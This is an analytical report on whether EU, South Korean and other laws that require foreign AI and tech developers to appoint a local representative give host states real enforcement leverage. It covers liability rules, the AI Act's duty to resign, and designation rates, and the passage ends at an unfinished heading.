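# Whether local representative mandates give states real leverage over foreign AI developers

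## What a local representative mandate is and how it could create leverage

A local representative mandate legally requires a foreign company that serves a country's residents to name a person or firm inside the country who can receive official communications and deal with regulators on its behalf. Some laws call this representative a domestic agent or a legal representative, and lawyers call naming one designation. EU laws on data protection, cybersecurity, terrorist content, online platforms and health records impose this duty, according to a survey by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). The EU's AI Act now also requires developers outside the EU to appoint a representative, which it calls an authorised representative, before they put a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many tasks and that other companies can build into their products) on the EU market. South Korea's AI law contains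 a similar duty.

The mandate responds to the difficulty of enforcing a law against a company based abroad. Most frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, have their headquarters in the United States or China (their home states). Another state whose residents use their services (a host state) can pass a law that covers them, but its officials cannot search an office in San Francisco or Hangzhou or take a fine out of the company's bank account.

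### Making rules and enforcing them

International lawyers call the power to make binding rules prescriptive jurisdiction and the power to carry them out enforcement jurisdiction. *Jurisdiction in Cyberspace* (van Benthem, Kulesza and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by European and Chinese lawyers, traces this distinction to the *Lotus* judgment of 1927. The Permanent Court of International Justice found no general ban on a state applying its laws to people and acts abroad, but it found that a state may not use its power inside another state's territory unless a rule permits it.

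The rule in the first half of that judgment has since become stricter. States now expect a lawmaker to show some link to the conduct, such as substantial effects on its territory. It is unclear how substantial the effects must be, and some lawyers dispute the test outside economic law because almost anything online can affect almost anything else. Even so, data protection laws now commonly have extraterritorial scope, meaning they claim to cover conduct or companies outside the country's borders. *The Challenges Faced by the Extraterritorial Scope*, Azzi's study of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), points to Australian, Singaporean and American laws with a similar reach. The second half of *Lotus* still holds, so officials generally need another state's consent to enforce anything there.

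*Against Cyberanarchy* (Goldsmith, 1998) points out that Tobago can pass a law that claims to bind the whole world, but the law has effect only as far as Tobago can enforce it. In general, a state can enforce its laws against people with a presence or assets on its territory, people against whom a foreign court will carry out its judgments, and people it can extradite. The last two depend on another government's help, so a host state acting alone can rely only on presence and assets. A state that mandates a local representative is trying to create some presence where the company has none. The mandate gives the state a representative, but whether it also gives the state leverage over the company depends on the kind of representative the law requires.

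### Grades of local presence

The weakest kind of local representative only receives official papers. Under the German Banking Act, for example, banks that outsource work to a company outside the EU must ensure by contract that the company appoints an agent in Germany to receive notices from the authorities. The GDPR's representative does a little more, because regulators and members of the public can also put questions to it. According to Taylor Wessing, regulators can punish the representative for breaching its own duties but not for the company's violations.

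A mandate can also require the representative to provide documents. Under the EU's Data Governance Act, which covers companies that broker data, the representative must give authorities comprehensive information on compliance when they ask for it, and failure to do so can lead to suspension of the service. This gives the regulator evidence it would otherwise have to request through the company's home state.

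Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, a representative can be held liable for the company's breaches as well as its own. The EU regulation on health data goes further and makes the representative jointly and severally liable with the manufacturer of a health record system, so a claimant can pursue either for the whole sum. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, EU laws rarely made representatives liable at first but increasingly do so now.

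A fourth grade of mandate requires resident employees. India's 2021 rules require certain social media companies to have at least three responsible staff living in the country. One of them, a chief compliance officer drawn from senior management, risks up to seven years in prison if the company disobeys. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2021), an American digital rights group, reports that critics call such rules "hostage provisions". It groups the then-draft Digital Services Act with them, which seems a stretch because a company can meet that law's requirement by appointing an outside firm.

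The strongest form of mandate requires a local subsidiary with assets. Russia's "landing law" comes close. According to Mondaq's *Landing of the International IT Companies in Russia*, a company covered by the law must open a subsidiary, branch or representative office that answers official requests, appears in court and carries out the authorities' decisions. But such an office need not hold much money, and assets worth seizing usually come from doing real business in the country.

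The case of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of threat detection systems, suggests what a subsidiary adds. In April 2024 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, inspected the company's premises in Poland and the Netherlands as part of an investigation of foreign subsidies. It demanded 21 mailboxes stored on servers in China, under threat of fines and periodic penalty payments, according to the law firm Van Bael & Bellis (2026). EU judges declined to suspend the demands in an interim ruling. Skadden's *EU Court Upholds Commission's Power To Demand Data Held by Foreign Companies* (2024) notes that the ruling left open whether a subsidiary must fetch data that it cannot technically reach from the EU. In May 2026 the Chinese government forbade anyone to assist with the demands, and by mid-June the court had not ruled on the main case, according to Simmons & Simmons' *FSR and Nuctech* (2026).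 The Commission therefore had a strong claim to the mailboxes but could not be sure of getting them, even though the subsidiary had premises and staff.

Companies distinguish sharply between the grades. When South Korea proposed requiring foreign online sellers to appoint a local agent, the CCIA (2024), a technology trade association, wrote that this duty was "not per se problematic", but it objected to a clause that would force a company with a Korean subsidiary to designate that subsidiary as its agent.

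### When a company gives way

Leverage here means the ability to change what a company does. Regulators care about substantive compliance, which means obeying the rules that the representative exists to help enforce. Designating a representative is, alone, weak evidence of leverage, because a company can cheaply hire a firm to receive letters without making potentially expensive changes to how it tests, documents or releases a model.

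A rough decision rule helps to keep the two apart. Take a company that cares only about expected money over a single period. It complies when

> cost of complying < (chance of a fine × fine × share collectible) + (chance of restriction × local profit lost)

The share collectible is the part of the fine that the state can collect. Restriction covers access orders, which block, suspend or delist a service inside the country, and other measures that close the market. Dan Jerker Svantesson, a law professor, calls these "market destroying measures". His examples include a ban on trading in the country and a rule that makes debts owed to the company unenforceable there. A state can impose them without acting outside its territory, and he argues that scholars have underrated them for that reason.

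The figures below are invented, and amounts are in millions of euros. The fine is 15, the chance of a fine is 0.5, the share of the fine that can be collected is 0.1, and the chance of restriction is 0.1.

| | Larger market | Smaller market |
|---|---|---|
| Local profit | 100 | 20 |
| Threat from the fine (0.5 × 15 × 0.1) | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Threat from restriction (0.1 × local profit) | 10 | 2 |
| Total threat | 10.75 | 2.75 |
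| Cost of complying | 5 | 5 |
| Result | complies | does not comply |

Almost all of the threat comes from the possible loss of the market rather than the fine. With these numbers, the company complies once its local profit exceeds 42.5. By the same arithmetic, a company may name a representative but still ignore the costlier rules. The company in the smaller market will do this if a representative costs 0.05 a year and the expected penalty for failing to name one is 0.275.

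A company leaves a market when complying with the law and disobeying it would each cost more than the market earns. If the market earns 4, complying costs 5, and the total threat for disobeying is only 1.15, the company stays and disobeys. It would leave if disobeying also cost more than 4.

Of these terms, a representative could most easily change the chance of a fine. A company with a local address cannot plausibly claim that it never received the order, and a representative who holds documents makes a violation easier to prove. Yet raising the chance of a fine from 0.5 to 1 increases the threat in the smaller market only from 2.75 to 3.5, so a postal contact cannot bring it to the 5 the state needs.

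The share collectible matters more. If a liable representative or a subsidiary's assets made the whole fine collectible, the threat in the smaller market would be 9.5 and the company would comply. A share just above 0.4 would be enough to make it comply. In the market that earns 4, making the whole fine collectible would drive the company out. But a representative who can pay is hard to find. Azzi doubts that many people will accept a large liability on behalf of a foreign company, and notes that those who do may have neither the money to cover a penalty nor much influence over the company. A representation firm with €1 million in assets adds at most about 0.07 to the share collectible of a €15 million fine.

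A representative affects the chance of restriction only indirectly. Failure to name one is easy to prove, so lawmakers can make it the trigger for blocking a service. Local profit depends on customers, which a mandate doesn't change. A representative also can't do much about the burden of complying, which the home state can increase by forbidding cooperation, as China did in the Nuctech case.

The rule also has no terms for reputation or for an employee's fear of prison, which is how the resident-employee grade works. Azzi cites a law firm's view that Google obeyed the *Google Spain* judgment, on removing search results about individuals, so promptly because it feared for its reputation. That may be right, but Google also had a Spanish subsidiary and a large European business to lose, so the case is not clear evidence that reputation had a separate effect. Azzi expects reputation to have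 a weak effect on smaller companies that do not sell to consumers.

### How a foreign model reaches users

A developer's local profit and the chance that its model will be restricted both depend on how the model enters the country. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on the AI Act, summarised in Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025), count many routes as placing a model on the EU market, including web chatbots, mobile apps, programming interfaces, cloud services and public repositories. The legal claim is much the same for each route, but the points at which a state can intervene differ.

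When a developer serves users through its own app or website, the state can restrict access without the developer's cooperation by ordering an app store to delist the app or network operators to block the site. The developer then loses whatever its local subscribers were paying.

When a developer offers its model through a programming interface, the local party is the business customer whose software sends requests to the developer's servers. The people who use the model may never see the developer's name. Azzi suggests that data protection regulators could seek court orders against a foreign company's local partners, and the same approach would work against a business that builds on a foreign model. The developer can also face legal exposure in markets where it doesn't sell. If a firm outside the EU builds a model into a product and sells it in the EU, the Commission will generally treat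 the original developer as the model's provider, unless the developer has clearly excluded such use.

Cloud resellers offer a developer's model alongside their own computing services and can impose their own controls on it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes how Google's cloud platform runs its own filter for child abuse images on the Anthropic models it hosts, and keeps 60 days of prompts and responses for certain models regardless of the developer's own practice. A reseller with data centres and staff in the host state is already the kind of target that a mandate tries to create. It can monitor, filter or cut off a model, but it cannot change how the developer trained it. Ansari rates seven of twenty possible controls as primary tools for a state acting alone, including identity checks on customers, licences for each deployment and an off-switch. All seven require a company inside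 the territory to cooperate, and a determined company can move its computing elsewhere.

The last route is downloadable weights, the trained parameters of an open-weight model, which anyone can run on their own machines. *Beyond Release* (2025) gives the example of Meta's Llama models, which users can download from Meta's websites and from the hosting platforms Hugging Face and Kaggle. A state can put pressure on those platforms and on local companies that run the model. But the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) stresses that a developer cannot revoke a release, and a copy on a private laptop involves no intermediary for the state to pressure. Free downloads may also earn the developer little or nothing in the host state. The threat of restriction then falls to almost zero, leaving only the fine, which is 0.75 in the invented example.

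The EU's representative duty is also weakest for open-source models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the AI Act, foreign developers of free and open-source models may be exempt from appointing a representative. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable ones. Their developers must still appoint a representative, who can receive an order to stop distributing the model, but nobody can recall the copies that users have already downloaded.

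## What a representative must do and what it can be punished for

A local representative's job differs across EU data protection, platform and AI law. The GDPR left unclear whether a representative is liable for the company's violations, and an English court later decided that it is not. The Digital Services Act expressly provides for that liability. The AI Act requires some representatives to check more than either earlier law does, but it attaches fines to only some of their duties.

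### The GDPR's representative

Article 27 of the GDPR applies to a company that has no establishment in the EU but offers goods or services to people there or monitors their behaviour there. In its Guidelines 3/2018, the European Data Protection Board, where national regulators agree on how to interpret the GDPR, gives the example of a photo album website run from Turkey. The site works in several European languages, takes euros and ships to a handful of EU countries, so its owner must appoint a representative in one of them.

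Article 27 exempts only two groups from appointing a representative: public bodies, and companies whose use of personal data is occasional, involves no sensitive data or criminal records on a large scale, and is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. A company whose chatbot has regular European users would not be exempt. But a lab that handles Europeans' data through a real European office may fall outside Article 27.

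The representative can be an individual, a law firm or a consultancy, and can serve many companies at once. It handles questions from regulators and the public, and keeps a copy of the company's records of how the company uses personal data. The Board thinks the same firm should not also serve as the company's data protection officer, because that officer must work independently and a representative acts on the company's instructions. The company must tell users whom it has appointed, for example in its privacy notice, but does not have to tell regulators.

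The argument over liability began with recital 80. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs before an EU law's articles. Courts use them to interpret the articles but do not treat them as rules. According to the last sentence of recital 80, quoted by the law firm Bird & Bird, a company's failure to comply should expose its representative to "enforcement proceedings". Article 27 does not repeat this. It only requires the company to authorise the representative "to be addressed in addition to or instead of" the company, and it preserves legal action against the company itself.

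In its 2018 draft, the Board took the recital to mean that lawmakers intended regulators to act against a representative in the same way as against the company, including by fining it. The Board cut this passage after a public consultation, according to a comparison of the two versions on datenrecht.ch. Under the final 2019 text, regulators can start proceedings through the representative and send it the orders and fines they impose on the company, but the representative does not have to pay those fines. It is directly liable only for its own duties to keep records and give regulators information.

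### *Rondon v LexisNexis*

The High Court in London considered the broader reading in 2021. Baldo Sansó Rondón, a businessman living in Italy, objected to his profile in a database that World Compliance, an American company, runs. Businesses use the database to check customers for links to money laundering and terrorism. He sued World Compliance's representative, LexisNexis Risk Solutions UK. He wanted it to erase his data, notify everyone who had seen the profile, and pay him compensation. LexisNexis asked the court to throw out the claim, arguing that he had sued the wrong company.

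Bindmans' *Case comment* (2021) sets out both sides' arguments. LexisNexis relied on the words "to be addressed" to argue that a representative is someone people can contact, not someone they can sue in the company's place. Rondón argued that the law requires a representative "for the purposes of ensuring compliance", so the representative must embody the company locally and be liable alongside it.

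Mrs Justice Collins Rice found that the representative has a "considerably fuller role than a mere postbox", but she struck out the claim, partly because of how the law was drafted. She reasoned that making a local firm answerable for everything a foreign company does with personal data would be a far more ambitious policy than Article 27's modest wording reflects. She held that lawmakers who wanted that result would have stated it clearly in an article, and that one sentence of a recital could not impose it.

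The judge also had a practical objection. Courts and regulators can order a company to erase data, for example, because the company controls how and why it uses the data. A representative has no such control, and she saw no sign that the GDPR gives it any contractual power to compel the company. This objection matters more for AI than the drafting point, because better drafting cannot remove it. A Dublin firm that represents an American lab cannot retrain the lab's model, whatever the law makes the firm liable for.

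The ruling does not bind courts in the EU, and no higher English court reviewed it. The judge allowed an appeal, but the parties settled before the January hearing, according to Global Data Review's *LexisNexis article 27 liability case settles*. Still, the ruling matches the Board's final guidelines, so a claimant in the EU would struggle to get a different result. Bindmans notes that people in Rondón's position now need a court's permission to serve a claim on the company abroad, a step that a local representative might have spared them. Companies still have a reason to appoint a representative, because regulators can fine them if they don't, as the Dutch authority fined the website Locatefamily.com.

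### Direct liability under the Digital Services Act

Article 13 of the Digital Services Act covers online intermediaries, from hosting companies to social networks, that serve the EU without an establishment there. Such a company must appoint a legal representative in a country where it offers its services, notify that country's regulator, and publish the representative's contact details. Article 13(3) allows authorities to hold the representative liable for breaches of the Act, and they can still pursue the company.

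This is the kind of clear provision that Collins Rice could not find in the GDPR. The Act also partly meets her practical objection, because the company must give its representative the powers and resources to cooperate with authorities and comply with their decisions. If a company hands over less power than the law requires, the regulator can treat that as a further breach, but it then faces the original problem of punishing a company abroad.

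The Act also uses jurisdiction to reward companies that appoint a representative. If a company has no EU establishment, the country where its representative is based supervises it, so the company in effect chooses its regulator. If it appoints nobody, every member state can investigate and punish it under Article 56(7). The regulators must notify one another and avoid punishing the same conduct twice, but the company still faces up to 27 of them. For a small platform with little to lose in any one country, this may be a stronger reason to appoint a representative than the fine. The reward is weaker for the largest platforms, because the European Commission supervises their main duties whether or not they appoint one.

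The GDPR offers no similar reward. A company can deal with a single lead regulator only if it has an establishment in the EU, and under the Board's guidelines a representative's office does not count as one.

Article 13 can also apply to AI developers. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act expressly provide for AI systems large enough to count as very large online platforms or search engines.

### What the AI Act asks of a representative

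The most important representative requirement for frontier labs is Article 54 of the AI Act, which covers general-purpose AI models. It has applied since 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, but developers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

A developer established outside the EU must appoint a representative by written mandate before it places a model on the EU market. Stephenson Harwood's *The Role of the Authorised Representative under the EU AI Act* (2024) advises that a letter of appointment is enough but recommends a fuller contract to divide costs and risks. Stephenson Harwood also expects some developers to name a European subsidiary and others to hire a professional firm. The choice matters because a subsidiary has easier access to the developer's documents and staff but is much less likely to report its own parent.

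Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, a law firm's copy of the text, lists the representative's tasks. The representative must first verify that the developer has drawn up the required technical documentation and met all its obligations under Article 53, which include giving information to businesses that build on the model and having a copyright policy. If the model has systemic risk, the representative must also verify compliance with Article 55, which requires the developer to test the model, protect it from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

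Verifying all this could take a lot of work. A representative can check in minutes that a document exists, but few representation firms have the expertise to check that a lab has adequately reduced the risk of, for example, its model helping someone to make a weapon. Friedl, writing for Taylor Wessing in January 2025, notes that verification may require access to a wide range of internal documents. The Act obliges the developer to enable the representative to do its work, but it sets no standard for how thoroughly the representative must check.

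The representative must then keep a copy of the documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market and make it available to national authorities and to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. If the AI Office makes a reasoned request, the representative must supply all the information needed to demonstrate compliance. It must also cooperate in any action the authorities take over the model, even when another company has built the model into its own product. Authorities can take up any of these matters with the representative instead of the developer.

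The representative checks and stores documentation and answers regulators, but nothing in Article 54 empowers it to change the model or stop its release. Stephenson Harwood therefore overstates these duties when it describes them as strict responsibilities to step into the developer's position. The duties also depend on the mandate. The developer must grant certain powers in it, and the representative must perform the tasks it specifies. If the mandate is too narrow, the developer has broken the law, but a representative that follows it may not have.

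Article 54 also does not require anyone to register or publish the representative's name. The AI Office can ask the representative for a copy of the mandate, but it has to know which firm to ask.

A model qualifies for the open-source exemption only if its licence lets people use, modify and distribute it, and its developer publishes the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use. Models with systemic risk are not exempt, and the Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of computing work, to train it. A foreign developer could therefore release several small open models without a representative and then need one for a larger model under the same licence.

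### High-risk systems and the new dates

Article 22 requires foreign developers of high-risk AI systems to appoint a separate representative. High-risk systems are AI components of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and systems for sensitive uses such as hiring or education. The text on the European Commission's *Article 22* page is close to Article 54, but it also requires the representative to give authorities access to the system's automatic logs if the developer controls them, help reduce the system's risks, and make sure that any required entry in an EU database is correct. The developer must also name the representative in the system's instructions for use, which makes the representative easier to find than one appointed under Article 54.

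Yet the Article 22 representative has less to verify. It must check that the developer has drawn up the right documents and carried out an appropriate conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements, but not that the developer has met every obligation. This may be because high-risk systems come with formal certificates and declarations that the representative can check, while general-purpose models mostly do not.

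Article 22 was due to start applying in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt until its developer significantly changes its design, though systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The amendments also let the Commission limit Article 22 for AI in products covered by safety laws that protect people at least as well. They did not change Article 54 or its start date.

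### Whom the AI Act lets regulators fine

For general-purpose models, the main penalty is in Article 101. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 101 Fines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, the Commission can fine "providers", the Act's word for developers, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 101 does not mention representatives, even though the European Commission's *Article 91* page shows that the developer "or its representative" must supply information the Commission requests. The fine for withholding that information falls on the developer.

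Article 99 covers most other fines. The amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for authorised representatives, but only when they breach their duties "pursuant to Article 22". This clause covers representatives for high-risk systems, not those appointed under Article 54. Friedl relies on it to argue that representatives under the AI Act face fines, but it supports that claim only for high-risk systems.

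On the better reading of the Act, nobody can currently fine an Article 54 representative for failing at its main tasks. A member state could arguably create such a fine, because the Act defines "operator" to include authorised representatives, and Article 99(1), as amended in 2026, tells member states to set penalties for "any infringement" by operators. But Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the chapter that contains Article 54, so a national regulator would probably have no authority to impose the fine. Courts also tend to want a clear legal basis before they uphold a penalty, as Collins Rice did. One narrow exception is Article 99(5), which punishes misleading answers to national authorities with fines of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover and does not limit who the offender can be.

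Even where the law allows fines on representatives, they may be small. For small and medium-sized businesses, the limit is the lower of the percentage and the fixed amount, and the percentage applies to the offender's own turnover. A hired representation firm with €2 million in annual turnover would risk at most €60,000 for breaching Article 22, while a developer with €10 billion in turnover would risk €300 million for its own breaches. A developer's subsidiary would probably not get the lower limit, because the EU generally counts the parent company's size when deciding whether a business is small or medium-sized.

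Article 99 leaves a gap in its fines for companies that appoint no representative. Friedl suggests that regulators could fine them under the clause on representatives' duties, but a company without a representative has nobody to breach those duties. Article 99 also covers the developers' duties listed in Article 16, but appointing a representative is not among them. Member states can close the gap in national law. The 2026 amendments close it for AI systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a lab's chatbot, because the AI Office can now fine companies for breaking any applicable provision, even one that Article 99 doesn't list.

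For frontier labs, then, the main risk in failing to appoint a representative is what the Commission can do to the developer. It can fine the developer under Article 101 and, as Friedl points out, restrict its model. This fits the previous section's arithmetic, in which the possible loss of the market accounted for most of the risk.

### The duty to resign

Both AI Act articles require the representative to end its mandate if it "considers or has reason to consider" that the developer is breaking the Act. It must then immediately tell the regulator that it has done so and why. The words "has reason to consider" mean that a representative cannot safely ignore evidence it has.

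Suppose an American lab's representative, a firm in Brussels, asks for the results of the safety tests that Article 55 requires. The lab sends a two-page summary, and an engineer lets slip that the lab never ran some of the tests. The firm now has reason to think the lab is breaking the law, so it must resign and tell the AI Office what it knows. The AI Office then learns of a violation it might otherwise never have found.

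The threat of resignation could be even more useful than resignation itself. A lab that loses its representative cannot lawfully place its next model on the market until it finds another, and any careful replacement will ask why the last firm left. The representative can therefore threaten to resign unless the lab runs the tests. The duty to resign also stops a company from using a respectable law firm's name to look compliant while it ignores the rules, and lets the firm drop a client that might damage it.

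When a representative resigns, the regulator loses its local contact just when it most needs one. The representative held the technical documentation and could receive the AI Office's orders. Article 54 does not specify who keeps the documentation for the rest of the required ten years, or who receives orders while the lab looks for a replacement. The lab may not even have to find one immediately for models already on sale, since the duty is to appoint a representative *before* placing a model on the market. A court would probably infer a continuing duty, because the requirement to keep documentation for ten years makes little sense otherwise.

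The duty also gives representatives a reason to accept a developer's assurances rather than investigate thoroughly, because an investigation may uncover something that forces them to give up a paying client. Fines could counter this, but an Article 54 representative that stays quiet probably faces none. Developers can also choose a firm that asks fewer questions, or appoint a subsidiary, which is unlikely to resign as its own parent's representative.

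Finally, the rule does not distinguish between serious and trivial violations. Read literally, it requires a representative to resign over a late document update, just as it would over a decision to skip safety testing. Representatives will probably give the developer time to fix minor problems and then argue that it is no longer in breach, but the text does not give them that time.

On balance, the duty's reporting requirement is valuable, but its resignation requirement is poorly designed. Lawmakers could keep the first and have the representative remain as a contact until a successor takes over its files. Currently, the duty works best when the representative has real expertise, several other clients and a reputation to protect.

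### What medical device law does differently

EU medical device law contains the same duty to resign but adds safeguards for the handover. Article 12 of the Medical Devices Regulation requires the manufacturer to agree arrangements for changing its representative. These cover the transfer of documents and the old representative's duty to pass on complaints that arrive after its mandate ends. The outgoing representative takes part in the agreement where practicable, which it may not be after a bitter resignation.

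Under Article 11(5) of the regulation, if a manufacturer outside the EU has not met its obligations, its representative is also liable for defective devices "on the same basis as, and jointly and severally with, the manufacturer". A patient whose hip implant fails could then sue the representative in Europe, and the representative would have to recover the money from the manufacturer. This gives the representative a strong reason to vet manufacturers before accepting them as clients and to drop those that break the rules.

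The arrangement depends on conditions that AI largely lacks. Device manufacturers must arrange financial cover for potential claims in proportion to the risk of their devices, and representatives must have access to an expert in device regulation. Insurers also have decades of experience with faulty implants. The harms that regulators fear from frontier models range from bad advice to catastrophes that no representative could pay for. Joint liability might therefore leave only the developers' own subsidiaries willing to act as representatives.

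AI representatives may face some of this liability anyway. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and it makes the authorised representative of a manufacturer outside the EU liable alongside that manufacturer for defects that injure people or damage their property. An AI Act representative appears to fit that description, at least if the developer supplies a finished AI system and not just a model. The representative could then face no AI Act fine over a chatbot but still have to compensate someone the chatbot harmed. Injured people would have a local firm to sue, though it might not have much money.

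Stephenson Harwood advises representatives to negotiate indemnities, in which the developer promises to cover their losses. Indemnities could make liability more effective than it looks, because a representative that has paid a claim can pursue the developer abroad for a private debt, and foreign courts are generally more willing to enforce a private debt than another state's fine.

| Representative | Liable for its own failures | Liable for the company's breaches | Must resign over breaches | Applies from |
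|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 27 | Yes, for records and information | No, on the Board's reading and in *Rondon* | No | May 2018 |
| Digital Services Act, Article 13 | Yes | Yes | No | February 2024 |
| AI Act, Article 54 (general-purpose models) | Probably not, apart from misleading answers to national authorities | Not under the AI Act | Yes | August 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 22 (high-risk systems) | Yes, by fines | Not under the AI Act | Yes | December 2027 or August 2028 |
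| Medical Devices Regulation, Article 11 | Yes, under national penalties | Yes, for defective devices | Yes | May 2021 |

### AI laws outside the EU

South Korea's Article 36 is the closest parallel to the EU's duty, but other countries are adopting their own versions. Vietnam's AI law, passed in December 2025, took effect on 1 March 2026. It requires foreign providers of high-risk AI systems to have a legal contact point in Vietnam. If a system must be certified before use, the provider must have either a commercial presence or an authorised representative there. Vietnam requires more presence as the risk rises, whereas the EU's Article 54 requires the same kind of representative from nearly every foreign developer.

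In 2025, Thailand's Electronic Transactions Development Agency consulted on draft principles for an AI law that would require foreign providers of high-risk AI to appoint a legal representative in the country. The proposal was still a draft at the end of that year.

Brazil's Senate passed a general AI bill in December 2024, but the Chamber of Deputies had not voted on it by the end of 2025. A separate law on protecting children online, enacted in September 2025 and in effect since March 2026, already requires foreign companies to keep a legal representative in the country who can receive court papers and answer to the authorities on the company's behalf. The law covers digital services that children are likely to use, which is broad enough to include popular chatbots, so Brazil may hold some AI developers to this duty before it has a general AI law.

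## How many companies appoint a representative

None of these duties has any effect until a company appoints someone. The designation rate is the number of companies that have named a local representative divided by the number legally required to name one. The number required to is usually harder to find, because a regulator must first work out which foreign companies meet the law's conditions. South Korea has done this for games companies. It also has separate representative duties for privacy and AI, and will add one for online shopping in January 2027, so it offers the best comparison. The EU has had such a duty since 2018 but has much poorer figures.

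### No count for the GDPR

Nobody seems to have published a systematic count of how many companies comply with Article 27 of the GDPR. Companies don't have to tell regulators whom they appoint, so no register exists. The number of businesses the duty covers is also unknown, so the compliance rate can't be calculated.

Many privacy specialists still believe that companies widely neglect the duty to appoint a representative. *Commentary on Dutch DPA's first fine for not appointing an EU representative*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says anyone can see the compliance gap by reading companies' privacy policies. It attributes the gap to misunderstandings about the GDPR's reach and exemptions, but gives no figure. In *GDPR EU representative enforcement continues*, Bell, the managing director of DataRep, writes that companies once overlooked the duty. DataRep sells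 representation to foreign companies, and claims of widespread neglect come largely from firms like it. These firms read a lot of privacy policies, so they may well be right, but they also have a reason to describe the gap as large, because they gain clients when companies start to worry about Article 27.

A researcher could estimate the gap by randomly sampling foreign websites that sell to Europeans and checking whether their privacy policies name a representative. But even a good estimate might mislead. The IAPP commentary quotes a defence lawyer's remark that "the bad guys do not appoint Article 27 representatives". If so, the companies that regulators most want to reach are the least likely to have a representative, even if most companies have one.

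The EU will have the same trouble with AI developers, because Article 54 of the AI Act does not require them to register or publish their representative's name. South Korea's AI law requires both.

### Games companies in South Korea

South Korea has required larger foreign games companies to name a local representative since October 2025. *Nine Months of Domestic Agent Designation for Foreign Game Companies* (Kim Se-hyun, 2026) reports that 80 of the 81 companies required to name one had done so by July 2026. Officials were pressing the last company to comply, and had confirmed that another 14 companies did not need a representative. By the end of September, all 81 had one.

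A rate of 100% could still include sham appointments, so the games regulator inspected the representatives of 80 companies on site between May and July. It checked whether each had a Korean address, was named in the company's terms of service, and was doing its job. Jung Jin-sung (2026) reports in *No Designation Violations at 80 Foreign Game Companies* that the regulator found no shell companies and no representative that it couldn't contact. It had not sanctioned any company for breaking the duty.

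The regulator was still investigating whether the same companies' games break Korean labelling rules, which include a duty to publish the odds for loot boxes (paid items with random contents). Officials had already complained in July about inadequate compliance with this duty and others. A company can therefore have a genuine representative with an office and staff while its games break the rules that Korean officials care about.

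The list of 81 also leaves out most of the foreign companies cited for violations. *A Hole in the Domestic Agent System for Foreign Game Companies* (Kwak Min-gu, 2026) reports figures that the lawmaker Kim Jae-won obtained from the regulator and published in October 2026. Over three years, the regulator asked 277 foreign games companies to correct violations, and only 40 of them, or 14%, were on the list. Of the 18 foreign companies that received a formal corrective order, 16 had no representative. Kim complained that the law had never required most of these companies to appoint one.

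The thresholds explain much of this. They depend on a company's sales and on whether any single game reaches 1,000 installations a day in South Korea. A company with 19 games that each get 900 installations a day would not meet the installation threshold, despite a total of 17,100. Kim described two unnamed companies that did not meet the thresholds, a French one that had received 22 correction requests over 19 games and a Chinese one that had received 30 over six.

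The 14% figure probably understates how well players are covered, because it counts a studio with a few hundred Korean players the same as one with a million. Most of the three years also fell before the duty began. Still, a list based on size selects a different group from a list based on conduct. The companies on the size-based list are not especially well behaved either, since 40 of the 81 had received a correction request.

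On 1 October 2026 parliament passed an amendment that gives officials a much stronger sanction. Kwak's *Games Industry Act Amendment Passes* (2026) explains that they will be able to order restrictions on a company's network service, including suspension, if the company fails to appoint a representative or disobeys a corrective order about loot box odds. The second ground matters more for substantive compliance, because appointing a representative does not protect a company from it.

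The amendment also limits whom a company can appoint. A company with a Korean subsidiary must name that subsidiary. If it has none, it must name a Korean company it controls, and it can hire an outside company only if neither exists. It must also train its representative and check the representative's work. These rules take effect six months after promulgation, so all 81 companies had appointed representatives before officials could block a company for not having one. The amendment does not appear to lower the thresholds, and eleven days after it passed, Kim was still asking for repeat offenders to be added to the list. The regulator's chairman replied that he had no legal basis for special measures against them and would raise the matter with the ministry.

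### Law firms and subsidiaries under the privacy law

South Korea's privacy law shows that the share of companies that appoint a representative also depends on which appointments count. The law already required large foreign companies to name a representative, and many hired a law firm. An amendment that took effect on 2 October 2025 requires a company with a Korean subsidiary to name the subsidiary instead and to supervise its work. Companies had six months to switch.

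A week before the change, the privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, published the results of an inspection. It found that 16 companies with Korean subsidiaries had instead appointed law firms or other separate entities as their representatives. Asia Business Daily's *Google, Meta, OpenAI, etc. Required to Designate Korean Subsidiaries as Domestic Representatives* lists the companies, which include Google, Meta, OpenAI, Microsoft, PayPal, Zoom, Booking.com and Spotify. AliExpress, Temu, Airbnb, BYD and Oracle had already named their subsidiaries.

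All 16 companies had a representative, which would satisfy a rule that accepts anyone with a Korean address, but none met the amended rule. The stricter rule matters to regulators because a subsidiary, unlike a hired law firm, is unlikely to resign and may have assets in the country. It is also awkward for companies that set up a subsidiary only to sell advertising or support customers, because that subsidiary must now answer questions about data its parent controls.

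OpenAI updated its Korean privacy policy on 1 April 2026, one day before the deadline. An official at the commission confirmed that the company had made the required appointment, according to Son, a reporter for the Korean news outlet DigitalToday. Her report shows that the deadline prompted one prominent AI developer to act, but it does not cover the other 15 companies, so it cannot be used to calculate the group's compliance rate.

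### Article 36 of the AI Basic Act

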